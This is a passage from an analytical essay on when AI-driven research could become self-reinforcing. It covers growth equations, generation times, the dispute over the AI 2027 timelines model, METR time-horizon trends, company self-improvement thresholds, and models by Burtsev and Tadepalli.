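The date is finite if this integral is finite. For the power law, the integral equals 1/((p − 1)·g), where g is today's growth rate, and this is finite for every p above 1. If the first doubling takes four months and p = 1.2, the first ten doublings take 23 months and the infinitely many after them fit into the next eight. With the same first doubling but p = 1.01, growth still reaches infinity, but takes 48 years. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) derives the same condition and shows that the formula gives the latest possible date if progress is at least as fast as the power law.

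Other equations accelerate without ever reaching infinity. Ord's main example is

dA/dt = k · A · log(A)

If dA/dt = k·A·log(A), then log(A) grows exponentially at rate k, so A grows as the exponential of an exponential. Each doubling of A takes less time than the last, and A eventually overtakes any ordinary exponential. But A never becomes infinite in finite time, because the time it takes to reach a given level is proportional to the integral of 1/(A·log(A)), which is log(log(A)) and rises very slowly but without limit.

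Ord finds this form plausible if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rises in proportion to the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from one another. He concedes that the range of such equations is narrow. Raising the logarithm to a power just above 1 makes growth reach infinity in finite time again, and a slight rise in the difficulty of finding ideas could end the acceleration.

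The table compares three equations, each of which starts with A tripling every year. For the second and third, the elasticity of dA/dt with respect to A is also the same at the start, at 1.2. (This requires A to start at about 148 in the second, since log(A) depends on the unit.)

| Speed of progress proportional to | 10-fold gain | 1,000-fold | Million-fold | Trillion-fold | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
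| A | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 12.6 years | 25.2 years | never |
| A·log(A) | 1.7 years | 3.9 years | 6.0 years | 8.5 years | never |
| A^1.2 | 1.7 years | 3.4 years | 4.3 years | 4.5 years | 4.6 years |

The second and third paths reach a tenfold gain about two weeks apart, so no one could tell them apart from early data. Forethought's lowest guess for the limits of software is a millionfold gain, which the two paths reach less than two years apart, both far ahead of the exponential.

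Jafari and colleagues want companies to estimate the elasticity from their own records and use it to certify that progress cannot run away. Ord doubts that any measurement over a limited range can do this, because the integral covers every level of A up to infinity. The elasticity of A·log(A) is always above 1, falling from 1.2 to 1.05 over the first millionfold gain in the example, yet A never becomes infinite. Nor does an elasticity of 0.9 today guarantee that A will stay finite, since the elasticity could rise later. Jafari and colleagues make a stronger case when they derive ceilings from a data centre's power supply and bandwidth. Such ceilings can rule out infinity whatever the elasticity, though they may still leave room for a great deal of progress.

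The local measurement is the right one for a bootstrap point, because with hardware and staff held fixed, acceleration begins when the elasticity rises above 1, whatever happens later. Ord gives the example of a capability measure growing by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If the pattern continued, A would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. It would increase about 1,300-fold in the first year but never become infinite, although many readers of the economic models would take the pattern as a sign that it was approaching infinity.

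### The time each pass takes

All these equations treat the feedback as continuous, as if a slightly better algorithm helped with research the moment it existed. In practice a company has to build and train the next system first, so capability rises in steps. Ord calls the length of a step the *generation time*, a term he borrows from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

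Let A_n be the level of capability after n passes round the loop. Then

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

If every pass takes six months, only a finite number of passes can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite however large the improvements are. With f(A) = A², the continuous equation gives a curve that rises to infinity on a fixed date (a vertical asymptote), while the stepwise version grows only as a double exponential. Capability also stays finite if passes get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

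A can reach infinity in finite time only if the passes shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite period, and A grows without limit over those passes. Ord calls the first requirement the Zeno condition, and no amount of growth per pass can make up for failing it. For example, if the nth pass takes 1/n years, there is no asymptote even if each pass multiplies A by 2^A. There is an asymptote if the nth pass takes 1/n^1.01 years, even if it adds only 1/n to A.

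In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a model, which Ord retells, in which each round of improvement takes less time than the last. Suppose AI does all the work of keeping Moore's law going, and the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI researchers would then run twice as fast, so the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and so on, with computing speed becoming infinite after four years.

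The following table shows the total gain in A under four assumptions. In each case the first pass takes six months and doubles A.

| Later passes | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 30 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months each, always doubling A | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Six months each, gains of 4, 16, 256 and so on | 8 | 32,768 | 2.1 billion | 9 quintillion |
| Each 20% shorter than the last, always doubling A | 4 | 128 | infinite | – |
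| The same, but never shorter than one month | 4 | 128 | 8,192 | 524,288 |

If passes take a fixed time and their gains grow, A never becomes infinite. If passes keep getting shorter, A does become infinite, but after two years it is 256 times as high on the first path as on the second. The second path catches up only in the last month before its asymptote, so the first path is the greater concern for anyone worried about the first two years.

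The last row is close to what Ord expects. Progress accelerates while the passes get shorter, becomes exponential at a faster rate than before once they reach their minimum length, and levels off as A approaches its ceiling. But the acceleration stops at the minimum length only because each pass brings the same proportional gain. If the gains grew from pass to pass, as in the second row, progress would keep accelerating even with passes of fixed length. A minimum generation time therefore rules out infinite progress in a finite time, but it doesn't rule out self-sustaining acceleration.

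How short each pass can become depends on what the loop improves. Ord's examples range from decades for a successor to the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, to months for a better pretraining process, to seconds for a new scaffold (the program that gives a model its tools and manages its work). The fastest loops probably achieve the least by themselves. An agent that keeps rewriting its own scaffold will soon run out of improvements if the underlying model never changes.

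Training runs are the main obstacle in the software loop. Better algorithms can shorten them, as Eth and Davidson argued, but a company that doubles its algorithms' efficiency has to choose between training an equally good model in half the time and training a better one in the same time. Experiments also take time, as does testing a finished model before using it to develop its successor. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows.

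None of this means that progress will be slow or safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the old pace. A model that goes to infinity can also be accurate across many factors of ten before it fails. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects a real infinity.

### An assumed curve in *AI 2027*

The choice of curve caused a public dispute over the timelines model behind *AI 2027*. The model, published in April 2025, forecast when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, meaning an AI that could do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. Its simpler version extended the trend in METR's time horizon, measured at an 80 per cent success rate, until it reached the task length that each forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need.

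The forecasters gave 45 per cent of the weight to a super-exponential curve. The horizon started at 15 minutes, the first doubling took 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before. If T is the length of the first doubling and α the reduction, the doublings take

T + T(1 − α) + T(1 − α)² + … = T/α

With these values, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

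In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, objected in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that this assumption largely fixed the result. The starting horizon doesn't appear in T/α. Before the end of 2029, even an AI that began limited to nanosecond tasks would pass a threshold of a trillion years. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the published code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026. The model also treated the 10 per cent as certain, although it was one of the numbers that mattered most.

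The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argues that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easy it is to double the horizon depends on how capable the AI already is. Fifteen nanoseconds is about 36 doublings below 15 minutes. If the curve is extended back that far, the first doubling would take about 16 years, and the curve would take more than 160 years to reach infinity.

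This answers the nanosecond example well, but the forecast depends just as much on the assumed curve. The date still follows from T and α, as the next table shows. Its second row uses METR's doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

| First doubling | Each doubling 5% shorter | 10% shorter | 15% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 7.5 years to infinity | 3.8 years | 2.5 years |
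| 7 months | 11.7 years | 5.8 years | 3.9 years |

The forecasters could estimate a range for T from data, but they relied mainly on conceptual arguments for α. They say these arguments were underdeveloped when the model came out.

One argument is that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would by definition have an infinite horizon, since the horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some stage grow faster than exponentially. titotal finds an infinite horizon unreasonable because it would include tasks that take a person an unlimited time. Its proponents reply that the AI only has to match people on those tasks, not solve everything imaginable. Their reply is stronger than the objection, but the argument shows only that growth must become faster than exponential at some point.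 As they acknowledge, growth could stay close to exponential until just before the horizon becomes infinite.

The other argument is that long projects depend heavily on planning, dividing up the work and noticing mistakes, and an AI that learns these skills for a two-month project can probably use them on a four-month one. Shorter tasks call for many separate pieces of knowledge. titotal suspects the opposite, because a beginner might get through a week's job by following tutorials while a year's job needs real experience, and because AI has far more examples of short tasks to learn from.

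Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, used his intuition to estimate how much easier each doubling is than the last. He judged the difference to be about 7 per cent when comparing tasks of a few hours with tasks of a few weeks, and 30 per cent when comparing tasks of weeks with tasks of years. If the first doubling takes four months, the doublings would reach infinity in nearly five years at 7 per cent and in just over one year at 30 per cent. Lifland calls these estimates weak evidence, and he chose a median of 8 per cent for the group's later model.

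Even if the time horizon became infinite, that would not demonstrate a feedback loop. Ord compares the horizon to an engineer's mean time between failures, which becomes infinite when a machine stops failing. A machine that is 100 per cent reliable at one job may be no use for anything else. The AI Futures Project expects the horizon to bend upward as effective compute grows, even if AI gives no help with research, but it expects the Epoch Capabilities Index to keep rising linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. Super-exponential growth in the horizon therefore reflects how task length relates to capability, and it can bring forward the date of automation without making progress self-sustaining.

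The model handled feedback separately, and titotal helped find a mistake in that part. The speed-up from AI rose from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. For the halfway point, the code used the geometric mean of those numbers, about 3.1. Extended back to 2022, the same rule gave a speed-up of 0.6, which would mean AI was slowing research down. The intended rule was to subtract 1 first, so that only the help from AI would grow exponentially. That gives a halfway value of about 1.9 and never falls below 1.

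Correcting this delayed the median date for a superhuman coder by nine months. All the corrections together, including those from a second critic, Peter Johnson, moved the median under Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55 to 30 per cent. The authors consider revisions of this size normal in a young field. By November 2026 the group again expected AI to take over research in 2027, but based that forecast on METR's findings at Anthropic rather than on this curve.

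### How soon the curves part

Both sides agree that many curves fit past time horizons. titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. One was the super-exponential curve, in which each doubling takes 8.4 per cent less time than the last. The other was a gentler curve whose logarithm is quadratic in time. The two were almost indistinguishable over the past, but by 2030 the super-exponential curve gave an infinite horizon and the gentler one gave a horizon of a few months.

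A more formal test gave the same result. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to METR's task results and found no meaningful difference in how well they matched. One is an exponential with a doubling time of 4.3 months, two accelerate, and the fourth levels off. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches a 50 per cent horizon of one month and of 125 years, a length some readers associate with fully automated coding. The brackets give each model's 95 per cent probability range.

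| Shape of the trend | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Logarithm quadratic in time | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Logarithm a power of time | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
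| Levelling off | almost never | almost never |

The dates when the three rising curves reach the first milestone span ten months, and the dates for the second span more than two and a half years. The true uncertainty is wider than the ranges suggest, because Moss had to treat METR's estimates of human working time as exact. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at an unknown date. The data hardly changed the date the analysis had initially assumed, so they contain almost no information about when, or whether, an infinity would occur.

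Other comparisons favour simpler curves, though not decisively. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, the shape the power law gives when p is above 1. The post *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* claimed that a hyperbola fitted better than an exponential, but it had fitted the hyperbola to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms. When a commenter fitted both the same way, the exponential had the smaller error, 0.107 against 0.141.

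In the comparison that linked the recent acceleration to reasoning models, Epoch AI found that two straight lines best fit the three measures that had sped up, with reasoning models on the steeper line. Epoch AI put the time horizon on a logarithmic scale, so for that measure the two lines mean one exponential followed by a faster one. Several accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, and a forecast depends heavily on which of these fits is used.

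The shape also depends on what the time horizon measures. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* used METR's data to find the longest tasks on which AI was more reliable than people. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the usual horizon over the same period.

Even on the usual measure, equal steps may not be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimates how difficult each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI and compares this with how long people took. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A burst of growth in the horizon can come from a range where longer tasks are barely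 harder, instead of from faster progress in AI. The paper's plot of each AI's underlying ability is almost identical to METR's original trend, so the flat stretch doesn't undermine the steady rise as a whole.

More data would help most for long tasks, where METR's measurements are weakest. Its public estimates become unreliable above 16 hours. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had been timed with people doing them, and the other times were estimates. Choices in the analysis also matter more as AI succeeds at nearly all the tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent but had less effect on earlier ones. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues had concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*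 (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Lifland expects the upward bend to become substantial at task lengths somewhere between weeks and months. The longest tasks in METR's suite take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian warn that difficulty could rise unusually slowly or unusually steeply beyond that length.

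## Where the threshold would lie, and whether it could be seen in advance

Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would not show when AI will reach the bootstrap point, because nobody knows how capable AI must be before the feedback sustains itself. Companies and forecasters therefore use other markers, most of which describe what AI can do or how fast it is improving. But the bootstrap point depends on how much each gain in AI adds to research effort, compared with how quickly ideas get harder to find (the condition is φ·r > 1).

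### What the proposed markers measure

Full automation of AI research is the most familiar marker, but its date depends on how much the automated work is allowed to cost. Cunningham and colleagues require AI to match human researchers at equal cost. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a looser test, under which AI must be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. If the price of a given level of AI performance falls threefold a year, AI passes Anthropic's test almost a year and a half before it would pass the same test at equal cost.

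Lifland and colleagues define the superhuman AI researcher by comparing a company that has only AI with one that has only the world's best human researchers. AI could win that comparison even if people working alongside it would still make it more productive, so it may reach this marker before full automation. It may also reach the marker after full automation, because the world's best researchers are harder to beat than a company's actual staff.

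These markers describe who does the research, not what it produces, so the bootstrap point could come before or after any of them, or never.

Anthropic's policy also has a separate test, which is whether the pace of progress has doubled, plausibly because of AI. The company compares the pace both with what it would otherwise expect and with its best rate over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Still faster progress must also seem likely if the trend continues. Readers had taken an earlier version to mean that researchers would be twice as productive, but Anthropic (2026) ruled out that reading in April. In the policy's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each used to triple in a year, which raised effective compute ninefold. Doubling that pace means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain. If compute still only triples, algorithmic efficiency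 must rise 27-fold.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model rates "High" if it helps OpenAI's researchers, relative to their 2024 baseline, as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. "Critical" requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a pace, sustained for several months, at which a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), none of the three models released that July reached High.

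OpenAI's ratings and Anthropic's pace test both measure how much AI helps now, but the bootstrap point depends on how much more the next gain would help. If AI multiplies one company's research effort by ten, and the next model would also multiply it by ten, the feedback is zero. Suppose that at another company AI raises research effort by only 10 per cent, but one more ECI point would make that 30 per cent. That point would increase effort from 1.1 to 1.3 times its level without AI, a rise of 18 per cent, which is above the 15 per cent needed when r is 1.

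A doubled pace can even last indefinitely below the threshold. Let staff and hardware raise research effort at a steady rate g_X, while better AI adds φ·g_A. In the growth equation, the growth of algorithmic efficiency then settles at

g_A = r · (g_X + φ · g_A), which gives g_A = r · g_X / (1 − φ·r)

Feedback therefore multiplies the old pace of software progress by 1/(1 − φ·r). The table assumes that software previously accounted for half of overall progress and that training compute keeps growing at its old rate.

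| Strength of feedback (φ·r) | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times the old pace | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.67 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.89 | 9 | 5 |

Feedback at two thirds of the strength needed for self-reinforcing progress would be enough to produce Anthropic's doubling, and feedback at 0.89 of that strength would be enough to produce OpenAI's fivefold pace. In both cases, progress would slow once staff and hardware stopped growing.

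### Burtsev's ratio

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a marker for the strength of the feedback itself:

R_AI = χ · a / σ

Here a is how much a small gain in AI's research ability would raise research productivity if nothing limited it. The factor χ, between 0 and 1, is the share of that benefit that reaches the next system after testing, training and deployment. The denominator σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small gain grows from one development cycle to the next if the ratio is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

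This is close to the condition for a bootstrap point. If capability is the logarithm of A, then χ·a corresponds to λ·φ in the growth equation and σ to β, so the ratio is φ·r. But Burtsev argues that the crossing need not happen at any particular level of AI capability. With a = 3 and σ = 2, a company that uses half of the potential benefit (χ = 0.5) has a ratio of 0.75. Another company with the same AI, but with faster testing that raises χ to 0.8, has a ratio of 1.2. The bootstrap point is therefore a level of capability only for a given way of organising research.

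Measuring one company's ratio can also fail to reveal a threshold that several companies cross together. Suppose two companies each have a ratio of 0.7, and each company's improvements also help the other with a strength of 0.4, because they share tools or hire each other's staff. A gain made at both companies then produces a further gain 1.1 times as large (0.7 + 0.4), so the pair can sustain an acceleration that neither could alone. In one of Burtsev's simulations, an open group of such companies goes from human-level to far superhuman AI in 2.8 years, while more secretive laboratories take 6.1 years despite putting in more effort. He chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and nobody has measured how much AI companies speed one another up.

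### Crossing before the curve bends

Burtsev's most important claim for forecasters is that a system can pass the threshold well before capability curves show any acceleration. When R_AI is just above 1, each cycle adds very little. However much research a company does, an extra gain can grow by at most a factor of R_AI per cycle. If R_AI is 1.1 and each cycle takes six months, the gain takes at least 3.6 years to double.

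His simulations place AGI (broadly human-level AI) halfway to the limits of current methods and ASI (far superhuman AI) four fifths of the way. The table below gives his dates and the ratios his formula implies.

| Scenario | Ratio at the start | Highest ratio | Years to AGI | Further years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
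| Weak feedback above the threshold | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The transient takeoff is above the threshold from the first day, but solving Burtsev's equations for this case shows progress only about 4 per cent faster after two years than at the start, and 25 per cent faster after four. Measurements as uncertain as METR's at Anthropic could not detect a change of that size. In the rapid transition, progress is about 8 per cent faster after one year and 45 per cent faster after two, and ASI arrives before the end of the fifth year.

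A rule that waits for visible acceleration can therefore leave little time to act, or never apply at all. In the rapid transition, the pace doubles after about 2.7 years and reaches five times its starting value after 3.8 years, some eight months before AGI. If the rule required that fivefold pace to last six months, only about two months would remain before AGI. In the transient takeoff, the pace never exceeds 2.8 times its starting value, so a fivefold test would never be met, even though the process produces both AGI and ASI. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* similarly argues that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the Critical level applied, which would take only seven months at five times the usual pace.

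These years are not forecasts, because Burtsev based the timescale on expert surveys that put AGI around 2050 and had no data from which to estimate the strength of the feedback. A faster timescale would shorten the hidden stage and everything after it. The hidden stage does little harm in itself, because capability has hardly departed from its earlier path. The danger is that people could take the apparently unchanged trend as evidence that the threshold is still far off.

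A bend in the curve is also weak evidence that AI has crossed the threshold. In the smooth-scaling scenario, the ratio never exceeds 0.18, but feedback still brings ASI forward by 22 years. Burtsev recommends measuring, over successive development cycles, whether each gain in AI's research ability produces a larger gain in the next system. This could reveal a crossing before most of the acceleration occurs, but it requires internal data that companies have so far kept private.

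Even the simpler markers have been hard to judge with such data. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold it then used for automated research, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. In November, according to Cotra, the company said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" its test for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thought it had already met the test.

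### How a threshold can be crossed and then lost

Feedback can also rise above the threshold and fall back, as in the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect. In their example, training needs two processes, AI helps to improve only the second, and the compute costs add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If the second process uses a share s of the compute, a 1 per cent improvement in it raises overall efficiency by s per cent. As the process gets cheaper, s shrinks and further improvements matter less. If research effort depends on overall efficiency with elasticity φ, overall progress accelerates only while

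λ · φ · s > β + (1 − s)

The left-hand side is the boost from better AI. On the right, β is the rising difficulty of finding ideas, and 1 − s is the loss from working on an ever smaller part of the cost.

With Davidson and Houlden's central values of 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, and with φ set to 1, φ·r for a single process would be 2.4, far above the threshold. Suppose instead that there are two processes, and AI can improve only the one that initially uses 90 per cent of the compute. The left-hand side then starts at 0.54 and the right-hand side at 0.35, so progress accelerates. It stops accelerating when s, the improvable process's share of compute, falls below 78 per cent. By then overall efficiency has risen only 2.2-fold, although eliminating that process's compute use entirely would raise it tenfold. If the two processes start with equal shares, overall progress never accelerates.

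A low limit on possible improvement can end a spurt just as quickly. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the small programs that run a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels already use half of the chip's capacity, AI can at most double their efficiency. The researchers expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as with making a model run faster, and less with new model designs, which require expensive training runs to test. Rapid gains in the work that is easier to check would therefore be weak evidence that AI development as a whole can keep accelerating.

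AI development that has fallen below the threshold can cross it again. In Burtsev's model, the ratio falls towards zero as capability approaches the limits of current methods, but a new method raises those limits. With a = 3, a system seven tenths of the way to the limit has a ratio of 0.45. A discovery that raised the limit by half would increase the ratio to 1.2 at once, without any improvement in the AI itself. Progress might therefore come in several spurts, separated by periods in which people or AI look for the next method. Greater secrecy could also end a spurt that depends on companies learning from one another. In the example with two companies, cutting off all transfer between them would lower the combined ratio from 1.1 to 0.7.

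### Acceleration confined to tasks that are easy to check

AI research might also accelerate without AI's abilities in other areas accelerating to match, since the loop depends only on the *narrow* capabilities that help to improve algorithms. In the model by Cunningham and colleagues, the *broad* capabilities that raise economic output also accelerate only if each gain in algorithms keeps improving them by nearly as much as before. For example, if each doubling of A raises A's growth rate by 20 per cent, but a given gain in A then adds 30 per cent less to broad capabilities, the growth rate of broad capabilities falls to 1.2 × 0.7, or 84 per cent, of its previous level.

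They think the most likely version would cover tasks whose results are easy to verify, including algorithm optimisation and much of mathematics and programming. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best on such tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes new evidence that progress is uneven across tasks. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in November 2026 and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

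The failure at designing evaluations matters more for the bootstrap point, because designing evaluations is part of AI research. If other parts of research need the same kind of judgement, such as choosing a direction whose value will take months to confirm, progress on easily checked tasks will eventually leave the loop dependent on people. But the loop could sustain itself while AI remained mediocre at much else if companies can turn enough of the work into tasks that a computer can score. A few failed tasks can't show which is more likely, especially since METR chose them to test judgement.

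A narrow acceleration would also make the markers misleading. Anthropic's pace test refers to aggregate capabilities, but most of the available measurements cover tasks with clear answers, so the company could appear to pass the test when only those tasks had sped up. A marker based on economic growth or on AI that can replace all office workers could remain unmet even while AI research accelerated rapidly.

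### How the date depends on the threshold's location

A simple calculation shows how much these uncertainties affect forecasts. It starts from a 50 per cent time horizon of 16 hours in March 2026, about the longest that METR's public tests could then measure reliably. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 196 days for the whole trend since 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gave similar estimates of about 135 days for 2025, 185 for 2024 and 210 for the longer run.

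If the bootstrap point lies at some fixed horizon, the waiting time is the number of doublings needed, log₂(threshold/16 hours), multiplied by the doubling time. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000.

| Horizon at the threshold | Doublings needed | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.4 | 1.2 years (June 2027) | 1.8 years (January 2028) |
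| One working year | 7.0 | 2.5 years (September 2028) | 3.7 years (December 2029) |
| Ten working years | 10.3 | 3.7 years (November 2029) | 5.5 years (September 2031) |

The dates span 4.3 years. Moving the threshold from one month to ten years adds 2.5 years on the faster trend and 3.7 on the slower one, an average of 3.1. Switching to the slower trend adds 0.6 years for the one-month threshold and 1.8 for the ten-year threshold, an average of 1.2. The choice of threshold therefore accounts for about 70 per cent of the spread, and the choice of trend for about 30 per cent.

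The split depends on the ranges assumed. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, considers doubling times from three months (the trend for 2025 alone) to the original seven. With that wider range, the threshold's location accounts for about 56 per cent of the spread. The calculation also assumes that the horizon keeps growing exponentially, although other curves fit the past data about as well.

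Errors in measuring today's horizon matter less, but they aren't trivial. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would shift every date in the table by about five months on the faster trend and eight on the slower one.

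The range of one month to ten years is a guess, and a recent guess of this kind was badly wrong. The same early 2026 post suggested that models would need horizons of about six months to double the speed of research inside AI companies. METR found roughly that speed-up at Anthropic in October 2026, when the faster trend implies a public horizon of about 50 hours. Anthropic's internal models were probably somewhat ahead of that, but the gap between 50 hours and six working months is twentyfold, or a year and a half of progress on the faster trend. A bootstrap point is harder to recognise than a doubled pace, and it could lie below one working month and might already have passed.

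## How the verdict changes when all the assumptions vary together

Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter, but a forecast has to allow for errors in all of them at once. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli gives each of six uncertain quantities a range and draws values for all six at random 200,000 times. With chips and human staff held fixed, AI progress would keep accelerating in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that, because of how the model works, this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion.

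### Two limits on research effort

In the simplest growth equation, enough copies of a weak AI can replace any researcher. Tadepalli instead divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. AI can then contribute more through greater *efficiency*, which lets the same chips do more work on tasks AI already performs, and greater *capability*, which lets AI take over tasks that only people could do before. Doing an automated task better counts as efficiency, because in this model better work on a task is equivalent to more work from the same chips.

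Research needs every kind of task, so a surplus of one only partly makes up for a shortage of another. Let h be the share of tasks that only people can do, L the human staff, and X the AI labour that the company's chips supply, counted in equivalent researchers. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, total research effort is

R = 1 / [(1 − h)²/X + h²/L]

The table sets L at 1, so people working without AI produce an effort of 1.

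| Tasks that AI can do | AI labour 10 times the human staff | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 11 | 55 | 93 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 926 |

When AI can do half the tasks, a hundredfold increase in AI labour adds very little, because people can't keep up with their half. When AI labour is only ten times the human staff, automating 99 per cent of the tasks instead of 90 per cent adds nothing either, because the same AI labour has to cover more of them. (People would then go back to helping with automated tasks, and effort would simply equal L + X.)

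For any σ below 1, effort can't exceed L + X, however many tasks AI can do. Nor can it exceed

L / h^(1/(1−σ))

however much AI labour the company has. With σ at zero, this second limit is L/h, as in Amdahl's law.

Acceleration lasts only if both limits rise fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli defines two versions of r to measure this. The efficiency returns, r_E, count doublings of efficiency, and the capability returns, r_C, count doublings of the human limit. Both must be above 1, and in the long run the lower one determines the outcome. The human-only share never reaches zero in this model, so acceleration depends on how fast that share shrinks and doesn't require full automation.

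### Turning time horizons into automated work

The efficiency returns are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff, g_E/g_R. The capability returns are harder to measure because nobody has published a detailed list of AI research tasks that shows how many of them AI can do. Anthropic sorted its research into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it released only the totals.

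Tadepalli infers the missing figure from METR's time horizon. He assumes that an AI with a horizon of T hours can do every task that takes a skilled person less than T hours and none that takes longer. The human-only share h is then the share of all working hours that go to tasks longer than T. He also assumes that long tasks thin out according to a power law, known as a Pareto tail:

h ∝ T^(−k)

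He estimates k at 1.31 from 96 of METR's tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. Because the question is what happens on fixed chips, he counts only the share of horizon growth that comes from better software, s, which he puts at 46 per cent. With g_T for the growth rate of the horizon, the result is

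r_C = k · s · g_T / [(1 − σ) · g_R]

The power law is the weakest step. Tadepalli fits it to just 15 tasks, those longer than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while AI research includes projects that take months. If he fits it to tasks longer than one hour instead, k falls to 0.52, so each doubling of the horizon automates only 30 per cent of the remaining work.

Tadepalli uses only the speed at which the human share of the work shrinks, but the size of that share is also a useful check. Tasks longer than four hours make up 74 per cent of the working hours in his sample. With k at 1.31, an AI with a 16-hour horizon would leave people 12 per cent of the work. A 50-hour horizon, roughly what the faster trend implies for October 2026, would leave them less than 3 per cent. Yet in October 2026 METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most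 important parts of model training. Real AI research probably contains far more long or difficult work than the test suite does, and the share of work in longer tasks may not fall at the same rate.

### Six inputs and two conditions

The next table gives the six inputs. Growth rates are in log points a year, so 0.92 is a 2.5-fold gain each year and 1.93 is a doubling every 131 days. The last two columns show how r_E and r_C change if only that row's input moves from the bottom of its range to the top.

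| Input | Baseline | Range | r_E | r_C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of efficiency (g_E) | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 0.49 to 2.3 | 3.45 |
| Growth of research staff (g_R) | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 1.4 to 0.80 | 4.6 to 2.6 |
| Growth of the time horizon (g_T) | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | 1.07 | 2.8 to 4.2 |
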